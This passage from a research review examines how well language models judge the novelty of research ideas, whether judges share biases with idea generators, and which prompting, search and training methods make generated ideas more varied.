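Zyskind tested an equally narrow judgment, whether anyone has already studied a given research question. On 40 open questions from newly accepted papers, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered no 98% of the time. A model that always said no would have scored 100% on this set, but the six models also scored 89 to 99% on a mix of studied and open questions, with both groups weighted equally. In ordinary answers to a researcher, Astra plainly said the question was open only 8% of the time. It usually described related work as having mostly answered the question. A novelty judge built from such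 answers would underrate new ideas, even though the model can recognize that they are new.

In a further test, Zyskind took 40 studied questions, changed one or two parts of each to make an open version, and withheld the paper that answered the original. When the models estimated the probability that somebody had studied a question, they gave a studied question a higher probability than an open one 84% of the time. Their five-point novelty grades separated the two only 52% of the time, about the same as chance. Part of the reason may be that the grades measure originality, and changing one detail of a known question can make it unstudied without making it much more original.

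### If the human labels are wrong

Human ratings of novelty can be too noisy to test a judge. Wang and colleagues asked three doctoral students to rate 20 ideas, and the students' ratings of overall novelty had a correlation of only 0.143 with one another. If their errors are independent, even a perfect judge could reach only a limited correlation with their average rating:

highest possible correlation = √(3 × 0.143 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.143)) ≈ 0.58

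The model judge reached 0.504, close to that limit. It might have been nearly as good as possible, but 20 ideas are too few to rule out luck.

RINoBench reduces noise by excluding submissions whose reviewers differed by more than one point, keeping 3,535 of 6,410. That makes its labels more consistent and probably easier to predict than typical ones. But the review forms asked about "novelty and significance" together, so a judge that scored novelty correctly could still disagree with the labels. Zyskind also found that newer models recognised the papers behind 72% of the ideas with a score of 5 and 33% of those with a score of 1, so familiarity with a paper could help them predict its score. In his ranking test, though, the models did equally well on ideas they did not recognise.

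The labels for generated ideas in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* are weaker still, because nobody rated most of those ideas. As a check, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which idea came from a model. The pairs included all 21 on which Opus 4.6 had disagreed with the assumed label in the main test. The professor chose the human idea every time and considered none of the generated ones novel. Someone guessing would do this about once in a billion attempts, so the assumption is probably right for most pairs. However, this is one person's opinion, and something in the ideas may have revealed their source. The result does not contradict the Stanford study, because these human ideas came from some of the conference's best-rated papers. In the study by Sinhahajari and colleagues, model judges also gave high novelty ratings to generated research questions that experts ranked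 below human ones.

If the assumption were wrong, it would be unclear which prompt made GPT-5.4 more accurate on the mixed pairs, or how accurate any judge was on them. This would matter less for the findings that retrieval helps little and that the specialised checkers do worse, because both also hold for human papers, whose labels come from reviewers who broadly agreed.

When a judge gives different answers about the same two ideas, at least one answer is wrong, regardless of which idea is labeled more novel. Likewise, when two judges disagree about an idea, at least one of them is wrong. Current models still disagree. In *rTaste* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol searched for earlier work on the same 415 proposed experiments. Claude judged 387 of them distinct from existing work and GPT-6.1 Sol only 298, so they disagreed on at least 89. Their agreement was weak, with a Cohen's kappa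 of 0.27.

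## Do model judges share the blind spots of the models that write the ideas?

Model judges miss some weaknesses of generated ideas that experts notice, but it is less clear that they favour those ideas over human ones. Two judges rated research questions by GPT-5.5 at least as highly as the questions behind much-cited papers, while experts mostly preferred the papers' questions. In a different test, however, judges usually chose the human idea over the generated one. The evidence that judges reward repetition is weak. One experiment suggests that a judge gives higher novelty scores to a kind of question that generators overproduce, but the same model wrote and judged the questions.

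### What a shared blind spot would look like

An unreliable judge overrates some ideas and underrates others, and over many ideas the errors cancel out. A shared blind spot produces errors in one direction. Suppose experts and a judge score the same ideas on the same scale:

judge's score − experts' score = b × (1 if a model wrote the idea, otherwise 0) + c × (how often generators produce that kind of idea) + random error

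If the judge is merely unreliable, b and c are both zero. If it overrates generated ideas in general, b is positive. That distorts comparisons between models and people, but it does little harm to a developer choosing among generated ideas, because it raises all their scores equally. A positive c is worse for that developer, because the judge would give higher scores to the ideas that generators already write too often, and the shortlist would be more repetitive than the full set.

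Errors of this kind could have several causes. A model might prefer text that it wrote itself. Models from different companies might make the same mistakes because they learned from much the same text. Judges might also give high ratings to signs of novelty that generators are good at producing, such as unusual terms or a claim to fill a gap. The cause matters because switching to another company's judge would remove a model's preference for its own text but not a mistake that all models make.

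### Research questions from published papers

The most direct test is RQ-Bench, which Sinhahajari and colleagues released in June 2026. It uses research questions instead of full ideas, so judges don't have to assess a method or its chances of success. The researchers selected computer science papers from 2025 and early 2026 that had appeared at a conference or in a journal and were in the most cited tenth of their subfield. Language models then identified the earlier papers that had shaped each one and the questions it addressed. This produced 1,434 questions from 746 papers. Human reviewers agreed that the paper addressed the question in all 50 cases they checked.

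Six generators read the earlier papers, listed gaps in them and wrote five questions per case. Two judges, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap. The judges scored each question alone, then scored the paper's question alongside a generator's five. In both rounds, the researchers compared the paper's question with the generator's highest-scoring one.

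GPT-5.5 did best. When the judges scored each question on its own, its best question averaged 2.08 for non-obviousness, compared with 1.55 for the paper's question. Both judges placed it above the paper's question in 27.2% of cases, and in 49.1% when they saw all six questions together.

Two experts then compared the paper's question with GPT-5.5's best one in 50 cases, without knowing which was which. They judged only non-obviousness.

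| | Preferred the paper's question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Second expert | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

### Five chances against one

The judges' figures don't show that they prefer generated questions, because each comparison included five questions from GPT-5.5 and only one from the paper. A judge that ranked the six questions at random, without ties, would put one of GPT-5.5's first 5/6 of the time, or 83%. Gemini's figure was 82% in these 50 cases and 79.3% on the whole benchmark, so a judge with no preference could have produced much the same result. DeepSeek's many ties make its figures harder to compare with chance.

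Sinhahajari and colleagues also read the rise from 27.2% to 49.1% as a sign that judges break ties in favour of generated questions. But a judge that broke ties at random would usually favour the side with five entries.

Gemini leaned towards the human-written question when the alternatives came from the weakest generator, a small Qwen model. It scored the paper's question above all five of Qwen's for non-obviousness in 39.6% of cases, while a judge with no preference would do so in at most 16.7%.

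This is a blind spot because the experts disagreed with the model judges. The experts compared only two questions at a time and still mostly chose the paper's, while the judges' assessments apparently showed no such advantage. The size of the disagreement is uncertain, though. The second expert's preference, 28 cases to 19, could easily be due to chance. The two experts agreed in 60% of cases, compared with about 50% expected from their overall preferences alone.

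The papers' questions were also unusually strong competition, because they came from highly cited work and Gemini 3.1 Pro had worded them with information about what each paper went on to contribute.

### Narrow questions

The experts described many of the generated questions as narrow, often a small change to something in one of the earlier papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues first looked for this narrowness with embeddings, expecting narrow questions to be closer to the papers they came from. They found that the human questions were closer. In cases with one earlier paper, the human questions had an average similarity of 0.61 to it, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the generators' questions.

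They then asked the judges directly how closely each question was tied to a single paper, dataset or measure, on a scale from 0 (broad) to 3 (very narrow). Although the researchers used the broadest of each generator's five questions, the papers' questions were still broader on average, at 0.47 compared with 0.90 for Gemini's and 1.17 for GPT-5.5's. In the 50 cases that the experts had seen, Gemini rated the paper's question as broader in 41 and DeepSeek in 45. This result is stronger than the one for novelty, because here choosing from five questions favored the generators and made the gap smaller.

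So the judges could recognise narrowness when asked about it, but they still gave the same questions high novelty scores.

It is less certain that narrowness explains the experts' preferences, and their comments support this explanation better than the agreement rates do. The paper reports that the judges' verdicts on narrowness matched the first expert's verdicts on non-obviousness in 72 to 76% of cases. But the judges and the expert both usually chose the paper's question, which alone would make them agree 66 to 71% of the time. The judges matched the second expert in 46 to 50% of cases, slightly less often than expected by chance.

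### The warning against trivial combinations

Chen and colleagues compared model ideas with published papers and found that generators also overproduce combinations of existing work. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* contains some evidence about how judges treat such ideas.

The standard prompt in that study warns the judge that a haphazard string of existing methods generally doesn't count as novel. It also warns against imagining favourable details and against assuming that a new method is more novel than, say, a new analysis. Sternlicht and colleagues deleted all three warnings and had the judges choose again between highly rated human ideas and ideas by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a separate test, they deleted the definition of novelty as well. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the human idea, with ties counting as half.

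| Judge | Standard prompt | No warnings | No warnings or definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1 | 44.5 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.1 | 58.8 | 69.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 | 83.1 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.6 | 57.1 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3 | 68.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5 | 70.1 | 81.2 |

When the warnings were removed from the prompt, every judge chose the generated idea more often. On pairs of human ideas, removing them changed the accuracy of five judges by at most 3.2 points, while Sonnet 4.5 declared more than twice as many ties. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that generated ideas may tend more towards trivial combinations. If judges credit such combinations unless told not to, removing the warnings would help generated ideas the most.

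The last column counts against this explanation. If judges were naturally inclined to credit combinations, deleting everything should do at least as much harm as deleting only the warnings, but it did less harm to all six judges. The definition that remains when only the warnings are deleted may be responsible, because it counts a "non-trivial synthesis" of existing approaches as novel. The judges' readiness to credit combinations may therefore come partly from the prompt.

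The researchers deleted the three warnings together and didn't sort the ideas by type, so it is also unclear which of the warnings mattered. When judges rated ideas one at a time, deleting the warnings made three of the six judges significantly more accurate on the mixed set of human and generated ideas, and two significantly less accurate.

### Judges that rejected generated ideas

The same paper provides the strongest evidence against a general preference for generated ideas. Judges that rated one idea at a time were tested on two sets. Both sets contained the same 154 novel human ideas, but one added unoriginal human ideas and the other added generated ones. If the judges favored generated ideas, their macro-F1 should have been lower on the set that contained them. Instead, it was 4 to 8 points higher for four judges and hardly changed for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. These judges were at least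 as good at rejecting generated ideas as at rejecting unoriginal human ones.

However, the generated ideas may have been easier to reject because Sonnet 4.5 wrote them in one attempt, without reading any papers. A judge could be too generous to such ideas and still reject most of them. With other generators, the scores fell slightly in some cases and rose in others.

When judges compared two ideas, replacing the unoriginal human idea in each pair with a generated one lowered the accuracy of five judges by 5 to 23 points and raised that of Opus 4.6 by 5. Judges still generally preferred the human idea, choosing it more often than the generated one in 55 of the 59 combinations of judge, prompt and settings that the researchers tried on these pairs. With the standard prompt, even Sonnet 4.5 chose the human idea in 39.6% of pairs and its own idea in 25.3%, and declared the rest ties.

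Some judges scored below chance on pairs that included ideas from other generators. Those results are harder to interpret because the researchers assumed that the human idea was always more novel, which is less certain when a stronger model wrote the other idea.

### Leniency towards weak ideas of any kind

A judge can overrate generated ideas without favoring them. If it gives nearly every idea a score slightly above the middle of the scale, it will overrate weak ideas and underrate strong ones, whoever wrote them. b will then be positive if generated ideas are weaker on average.

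Many model judges do behave this way. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, where researchers had written all the ideas, the judges tried to find something new in an idea even when reviewers had found nothing new. In the survey of scientists by Bao, Evans and colleagues, three model judges rated hypotheses that the scientists had also rated. The judges' scores clustered in the upper middle of a nine-point scale, and explicitly encouraging them to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation by only 0.33 points. No judge's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any criterion, and the judges performed near chance at picking the more novel of two hypotheses.

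A small Qwen model that the researchers trained on the scientists' ratings picked the more novel hypothesis 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science. The hypotheses therefore contain enough information to partly predict the scientists' verdicts, but untrained judges fail to use it. Since models wrote all the hypotheses, the survey can't show whether the judges would have favoured them over human-written ones.

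Leniency may also explain a pattern in peer review. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compared reviews that people wrote with a language model's help with reviews that showed no sign of such help. The model-assisted reviews scored human papers 0.25 points higher on average and model-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. Model-assisted papers may have gained more because they often had lower scores to begin with, rather than because of favouritism. The model-assisted reviews used the middle of the scale more, and pulling scores towards the middle raises weaker papers most.

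*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports a larger gap in a simulation, where model reviewers scored the model-written paper higher in 66% of pairs and the human-written one higher in 26%. The win rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewers were biased or the model-written papers were better.

### Do models favour their own text?

Self-preference does not explain the RQ-Bench result. Both judges gave their highest novelty scores to GPT-5.5, a model from another company. For originality, Gemini gave an average of 2.67 to GPT-5.5's best questions and 2.39 to its own, while DeepSeek gave 2.91 to GPT-5.5's and 2.67 to its own. Gemini had also worded the human papers' questions, so a bias toward its own phrasing would have raised its scores for them.

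In other tasks, judges do rate their own model's answers higher. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions from physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

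Rank 1 is the best, so a positive value means that a model ranks its own answer higher than the other models do. The value averaged 1.22 places and was positive for all eight models. Every judge ranks the same text, so the quality of the answers can't create this effect. But a model could favour its own answer without recognising it. If it has a blind spot, such as a mistaken belief about a treatment, it may put the mistake into its answer and later approve of it as a judge.

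Difficult questions can also make self-preference look larger than it is. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier studies and added a control. Whenever a judge had to choose between its own wrong answer and a better one, they also had it choose between another model's wrong answer and the better one. On a reading test, Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance of being better, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Most of its apparent self-preference came from difficulty telling which answer was right. With this control, about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant, though some judges, most of them older models, still favoured their own answers.

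An experiment on story ideas bears more directly on novelty because it removed writing style altogether. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, gave ten models the same 200 one-sentence story elements and had each choose 20 that would work together, 30 times. Each model's selections were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The same models then rated all the selections on a seven-point scale.

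Models rated their own selections about the same as other models' selections, which suggests that a model's taste as a writer does not carry over to its judging. The average difference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. For originality, models rated their own selections 0.13 points lower. Labels had a much larger effect. Judges scored a selection 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when the prompt called it their "own" than when it named another language model as the source, whether or not the label was true. A system that asks a model to write ideas and then rate them in the same conversation may create this bias by accident.

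Most of these studies can show whether a model favours itself, but not whether models in general favour the same kinds of ideas, because they compare each judge only with other models. Ansari and colleagues and Chae and colleagues measured each judge against the other judges. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured self-preference as the difference between a judge's scores and "gold judgments", which came from a panel of three other models, according to Roytburg and colleagues. A preference shared by all language models cancels out in such comparisons.

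### Different models, similar mistakes

Research on correlated errors addresses that gap more directly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, examined the mistakes of ten judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between any two of them. That may sound low, but it greatly reduces the value of a panel. For judges whose errors all have the same correlation ρ, the standard formula is:

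effective number of independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For ten judges, this gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, the same figure Hossain and colleagues report. A larger panel would hardly help, because the result cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.21, or about 4.8. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models make more similar errors when they are more accurate or share a developer or base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a cheaper kind of judge, decision models. Using a judge from another company is therefore only a partial safeguard. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favoured themselves and other models that behave like them.

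These results are not specific to novelty, and even if two judges make the same mistakes, the model that generates the ideas may not. RQ-Bench gives little sign that the judges have a strong common taste. In the 50 cases that the experts saw, the two judges reached the same verdict 52% of the time, compared with the 47% expected from their overall preferences alone. Bao and colleagues report no evidence that models from the same company have more similar ideas than models from different companies, so if models do share a taste in ideas, it probably extends across companies.

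### What judges treat as signs of originality

Generated ideas could also score well because they have features that judges associate with originality. *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) looked for these features in ratings of students' solutions to engineering problems. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 72 people with science or engineering degrees rated each solution for originality and for how uncommon, remote from everyday ideas, and clever it was.

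GPT-4o-mini's originality ratings correlated much more strongly with its ratings for remoteness and uncommonness than with those for cleverness. When the models were first given three example solutions with scores, their ratings for the different qualities became almost indistinguishable, and some correlations between originality and the other ratings reached 0.99. People's ratings were more distinct, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.67.

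A judge that rates novelty by how far an idea seems from ordinary methods could easily overrate a proposal such as "Quantum Superposition Prompting", which sounds unusual whatever its substance. A judge that rates novelty by how uncommon an idea is can make a similar mistake, because an idea that language models generate constantly may still be rare in the published human work the judge compares it with.

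This is only a possible mechanism, because the study tested two small models from 2024 and did not include research ideas. In one of its two analyses for Claude 3.5 Haiku, cleverness was also the best predictor of originality instead of the worst. Despite their habits, the models agreed with an earlier panel of experts more closely than the people in the study did. The models' ratings correlated with the experts' scores at 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.44 to 0.47 for the people.

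In RQ-Bench, the mention of a gap is the most suspicious sign of novelty. GPT-5.5's best questions averaged 2.98 out of 3 for addressing a gap, compared with 1.98 for the papers' own questions. The experts said many generated questions imitated the form of a research gap without being very original. But the high scores may be literally correct, because the generators were told to find gaps in those same papers and turn them into questions.

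Polished writing seems to matter less, since removing it did not make the judges better at choosing the human idea. When Sternlicht and colleagues presented every idea as a short plan, the judges' accuracy changed by between −6.2 and +1.3 points with the standard prompt.

### Does repetition itself raise the score?

The closest evidence for a positive c comes from another experiment on narrowness. Sinhahajari and colleagues removed some restrictive instructions from the generator's prompt and had Gemini 3.1 Pro both write and judge new questions. The generated questions in the table are again the best of five on each measure.

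| Average score (0 to 3) | Original prompt | New prompt | Papers' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowness | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Originality | 2.39 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Non-obviousness | 1.81 | 1.46 | 1.41 |

The new questions were as broad as the papers' questions, and their novelty scores fell to almost the same level. Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that the judge scores narrowness as novelty. If so, it gives higher scores for something that experts consider a fault and that was excessive in the questions from all six generators.

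But the judge may have been partly right about the loss of originality, because a broad question is more likely to have occurred to someone before. Experts assessed 50 of the new questions and still preferred the papers' questions in 62% and 56% of cases. They never assessed Gemini's original questions, so we don't know whether they would also have found the narrow ones more novel. Narrow questions also aren't necessarily repetitive, since a generator could write a thousand that are all different.

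Repetition itself could plausibly raise an idea's score. Ansari and colleagues cite research in which model judges rated predictable text higher than people did. A generator assigns a high probability to an idea it writes repeatedly, so the idea may also be predictable to a similar model, which may then score it higher. But repetition could just as well lower a novelty score, because a judge may treat a familiar idea as an old one. The slightly lower originality scores that models gave their own story selections suggest this second effect.

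Researchers could measure c using a large set of generated ideas, such as the Stanford set, which has 4,000 per topic. They could count how often each idea recurs, then have experts and a judge rate a sample of common and rare ones. None of the experiments above recorded how often a generator produced each idea, so they don't even show whether c is positive or negative.

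## What makes generated ideas more varied?

Generated ideas become more varied when each request starts from something different, such as a persona, a topic or a researcher's profile, and when software selects ideas for what they add to a set. Training a generator on the scores of single ideas tends to make its ideas less varied, even when the scores come from real experiments. Most of the large gains in variety were found with stories, slogans and product ideas. For research ideas, nearly all the evidence comes from automatic measures, and only one study appears to have had researchers compare the resulting sets.

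The size of a gain also depends on how a study measures variety. Some studies compare wording, some use embeddings to compare meaning, and others sort ideas into categories. A generator that learns to describe the same method in many ways improves mainly on measures that compare wording.

### Changing the prompt

Deng and colleagues still have the best result from prompting alone. They combined ordinary personas with step-by-step revision, which made GPT-4o's ideas for fitness products more varied than people's. Revision without personas raised the number of category combinations from 85 to 152, still below the human figure. The conditions ranked in the same order with two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding revision to personas helped less when the model wrote its ideas one at a time than when it wrote all ten together.

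This increased the variety of ideas, which is more convincing than an increase in the variety of wording, although a language model sorted the ideas into kinds. Nobody rated the products, so the effect on quality is unknown. Nobody appears to have tried the combination on research ideas.

Carichon and colleagues tested 25 prompts on design briefs, most of them meant to break fixation. Two were plain controls, 19 adapted methods that people use, such as brainstorming, and four were specific to language models, including one that simply asked for ideas "outside conventional categories". Two of the prompts specific to language models and one version of brainstorming did best on novelty, while long prompts based on elaborate design methods often helped little. The researchers report in the main text that every method beat the controls, but they say in the appendix that several struggled to do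 so.

The novelty measure also favoured the special prompts because it used the control prompts' ideas as the baseline. An idea's novelty was its embedding distance from the closest of these. No people rated the results. As a rough check on usefulness, the researchers measured how many of the brief's keywords appeared in each idea and how predictable its text was.

Adding a surprising adjective to a brief made the ideas more novel, but it also made the ideas in each list more similar to one another. A prompt can therefore make ideas more novel without making them more varied.

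### Planning directions in advance

A developer who sends many requests at once can't include the other responses in each request. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for methods that don't need this information. They collected 150 responses per prompt and method from each of three models. The prompts asked for eight-sentence stories, uses for everyday objects, and slogans of up to six words.

The method that took the least compute was to ask for a response that would stand out from others to the same task. In a more effective method, the researchers used a single request to have the model name five broad directions, then asked for 30 responses in each. For comparison, they had the models write a full set of responses and then rewrite each one after seeing one or two others from the set. The table shows how much each method raised the average cosine distance between responses, compared with a plain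 prompt.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text processed by GPT-5.4, relative to plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to stand out | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.1 times |
| Five directions and request to stand out | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.6 times |
| Rewriting after seeing others (best version) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 3.7 times |

Planning increased variety at least as much as rewriting did, at less than half the cost. On average, seven or eight randomly chosen planned responses were spread as evenly over different regions of meaning as all 150 responses to the plain prompt.

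Average distance is a poor measure of near-duplication, though, and rewriting did better on the distance from each response to its nearest neighbour. The results also depended on which responses were in the prompt. When every request included the same three examples to avoid, the responses covered fewer regions than with planning.

Quality did not seem to suffer, but only automatic scores support this. For slogans, the main score measured only how rarely they reused one another's phrases. The method is also untested on research ideas and on sets of thousands. With 4,000 ideas, each of the five directions would have to supply 800, and the model might well start repeating itself within each one. More directions could help, since in *IdeaTaste*, giving each agent its own topic more than doubled the diversity of one model's research proposals.

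### Different ideas for different researchers

Repetition can also affect a whole research community if many people ask the same model for ideas. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for one idea for each of 24 AI researchers, based on a short biography and the titles of their papers, in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*. Two pairs of researchers received near-duplicate ideas, by the same threshold of 0.8 as in the Stanford study. Both pairs of ideas were about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis.

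Their method, DivAlign, starts with a more detailed profile. A model reads up to 15 of a researcher's papers and lists the direction of the work, the tools and datasets the researcher has built, and the problems still open. It then writes five ideas for that person and scores each from 0 to 1 on whether the researcher could carry it out, could defend it to experts, and would learn something from it. The average of the three is the idea's fit. Finally, software picks one idea per researcher, each time taking the remaining idea with the highest value of:

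fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest idea already chosen

For example, suppose an idea has a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.70 to an idea that someone else has received. Its score is 0.80 − 0.14 = 0.66. An idea with a fit of 0.77 and a similarity of only 0.40 scores 0.77 − 0.08 = 0.69, so the researcher receives that one instead.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 95 researchers in five areas of AI:

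| Method | Average similarity to the closest other idea | Average fit |
|---|---|---|
| Biography and titles, one idea each | 0.704 | 0.752 |
| Detailed profile, one idea each | 0.706 | 0.772 |
| Detailed profile, best-fitting of five ideas | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| Detailed profile, five ideas, penalty for similarity | 0.608 | 0.773 |

More information about each researcher improved the fit of the ideas but did not make them more varied. Having five ideas to choose from and applying the penalty both increased variety, and the penalty barely reduced the fit. Using a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write the ideas made them more alike, raising similarity from 0.663 to 0.689 without the penalty and from 0.608 to 0.620 with it.

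Some of the improvement was guaranteed because the same embedding network supplied both the penalty and the final measurement, so the human comparison is important. Sixteen AI researchers made a total of 64 comparisons between sets of five ideas, without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred DivAlign's sets more often for breadth, distinctness and quality.

This is the most direct evidence that a method produces research ideas that experts consider more varied. But those comparisons were with the simplest version, with biographies and titles, so the result doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. The fit scores are weaker evidence because Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the ideas and judged how well they suited each of the 95 researchers, who never gave their own opinion.

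### Keeping the best idea of each kind

Deleting near-duplicates or choosing each idea for what it adds to the set makes the set more varied, but neither method can add an idea that the model never generated. Evolutionary search produces new ideas from the ones it keeps. A model alters or combines earlier ideas, a score determines which are kept, and the process repeats.

*EvoGens* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of search to change research ideas according to their rank, look up literature for the changes, and merge complementary ideas. Diversity rose from 0.24 to 0.55 and novelty from 0.1 to 0.4, with similar quality. These gains are large for research ideas, but all the scores are automatic.

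Ideas can score well on measures like these and still be flawed. Chen and Zhang, whose search also improved diversity, describe proposals with contradictions or unsupported claims. One idea for monitoring industrial equipment combined seven components, including specialised sub-models, physical constraints, memory replay and hardware limits. Merging ideas easily produces such proposals, and their embeddings may well be unusual.

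Evolutionary search can also reduce variety if only the highest-scoring ideas survive. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that standard evolutionary search lost diversity on a wide range of scientific problems. The paper proposes selecting hypotheses with a probability that depends on their quality, so weaker ones still have some chance of surviving.

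A narrow search can still find a strong idea. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models searched for better ways to train small language models, and software ran an experiment for every idea. On a mathematical reasoning task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 discovered early that a simpler training formula beat the standard one, and it used that formula in every later round. Its results soon stopped improving, but its best idea reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the starting point and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment.

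Quality-diversity search protects variety by having ideas compete only with others of the same kind. Its best-known form is MAP-Elites, which *DéjàQ* (2026) uses to write training problems for language models. It works as follows:

1. Divide the possible items into cells, one for each combination of categories.
2. Put some starting items into their cells.
3. Pick a stored item and alter it.
4. Find the new item's cell and give the item a quality score.
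5. Keep the new item if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the item already there.

For research ideas, each cell could pair one of the seven kinds of gap with one of the seven kinds of method that Chen, Zhao and Cohan used to compare human and model ideas. A search would then keep at most one idea per cell, or 49 in total, so it would keep only one of a hundred good ideas for connecting two literatures by combining their methods.

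### When a model decides what is interesting

In some fields, software can assign each candidate to a cell by measuring it. *DEI* (2026) describes a search for small programs that fight one another inside a simulated computer memory. The search assigns each program to a cell based on its length, how long it survives, and how much of the memory it touches. No such measurements exist for research ideas, so a model usually has to classify each idea, judge whether it is new enough to keep, and rate its quality.

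*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) tried this on opinion pieces, stories and poems. A language model judged each text's quality and category. The search produced more varied, high-quality texts than the alternatives, but the researchers suspected that some texts scored well because of weaknesses in the judge. People also still had to specify which kinds of difference mattered.

A biased judge does more damage in a search than in a single round of scoring, because the ideas it keeps become the parents of later ones. Suppose half of the ideas connect separate literatures, half do not, and each new idea is of the same kind as its parent. If the judge keeps 60% of the connecting ideas and 40% of the others, the ratio between them grows by a factor of 1.5 per round. After ten rounds it is:

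1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

About 98% of the surviving ideas then connect literatures, even though the judge only moderately preferred such ideas. If each kind of idea has its own cell, the judge might still choose the wrong idea within a cell, but its preference for one kind cannot eliminate the other.

The cells do not, however, protect against bias in how the judge defines or assigns categories. A model that names its own categories could divide the subject it is biased towards into twenty cells and put everything else in one. The number of filled cells would then make the archive look varied, even though most of its ideas were about one subject.

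Similar problems can arise when a model decides whether an idea is new enough to enter the archive. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which searches for varied recommendations, a model compares each candidate with its closest neighbours in the archive. The archive kept growing, but the average distance between entries changed little after about 100 evaluations. The paper attributes this to new entries that differed from their neighbours but stayed within the region the archive already covered. This is consistent with a model that accepts candidates for small differences and does not favour distant ones. However, the flat average is weak evidence of a fault, since a few entries in a new region would barely change it.

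No experiment appears to have given a search for research ideas a judge with a known bias and measured which kinds of idea disappeared.

### Why rewarding novelty can make ideas less varied

Developers can also train the generator with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes ideas, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write ideas like those with high rewards. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes an earlier idea generator trained this way, with three reward models that scored novelty, feasibility and effectiveness.

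A novelty reward can discourage variety. A repeated idea normally earns the same reward each time, so the generator maximizes its reward by writing only its highest-scoring idea.

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), can make even a tiny preference matter. It compares each idea with others from the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

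Training makes ideas with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group contains six ideas of a common kind, each with a reward of 0.70, and two of a rare kind, each with a reward of 0.60. The advantages are about +0.58 for the common ideas and −1.73 for the rare ones. They would be the same if the rare ideas had a reward of 0.69, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. The common kind therefore becomes more common even when its reward is only slightly higher.

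*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that settling on a single best answer is harmful when the reward only approximates what people want, and proposes training on a range of plausible rewards instead. This seems sensible for research ideas because novelty judges are so unreliable, though the proposal is not specific to research ideas.

No published experiment seems to have tracked diversity while training a research-idea generator on novelty scores alone. The closest experiments rewarded ideas for how well they worked.

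### Training on the results of experiments

Si and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to propose better ways to train a small language model. In each round, software tested 128 ideas and rewarded those that lowered the error. Ideas that failed to run received a reward of 0.

Before training, 51 of the 128 ideas were versions of two suggestions: swapping one standard component for another, and averaging the model's parameters over the course of training. After 68 rounds of training, the number was 119. The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best reward in each round showed no clear upward trend. An idea that ran but changed nothing would have earned about 0.31, so the whole rise in the average could have come from fewer failures. Simple ideas ran more reliably, and training led the model to propose them more often.

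This is strong evidence because the researchers counted kinds of idea without using a judge. A generator can lose variety even when the reward is unbiased, because safe ideas get higher rewards on average. Favoring safe ideas is a poor approach for research, since one excellent idea is usually worth more than a hundred that barely help.

On a different training task, the researchers also tried penalizing ideas for similarity to the previous round's. Similarity stayed level, but the rewards were not markedly better, and the researchers stopped the run early. The penalty counted shared words, so the model could have avoided it by rewording the same ideas.

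### Rewarding different kinds of idea

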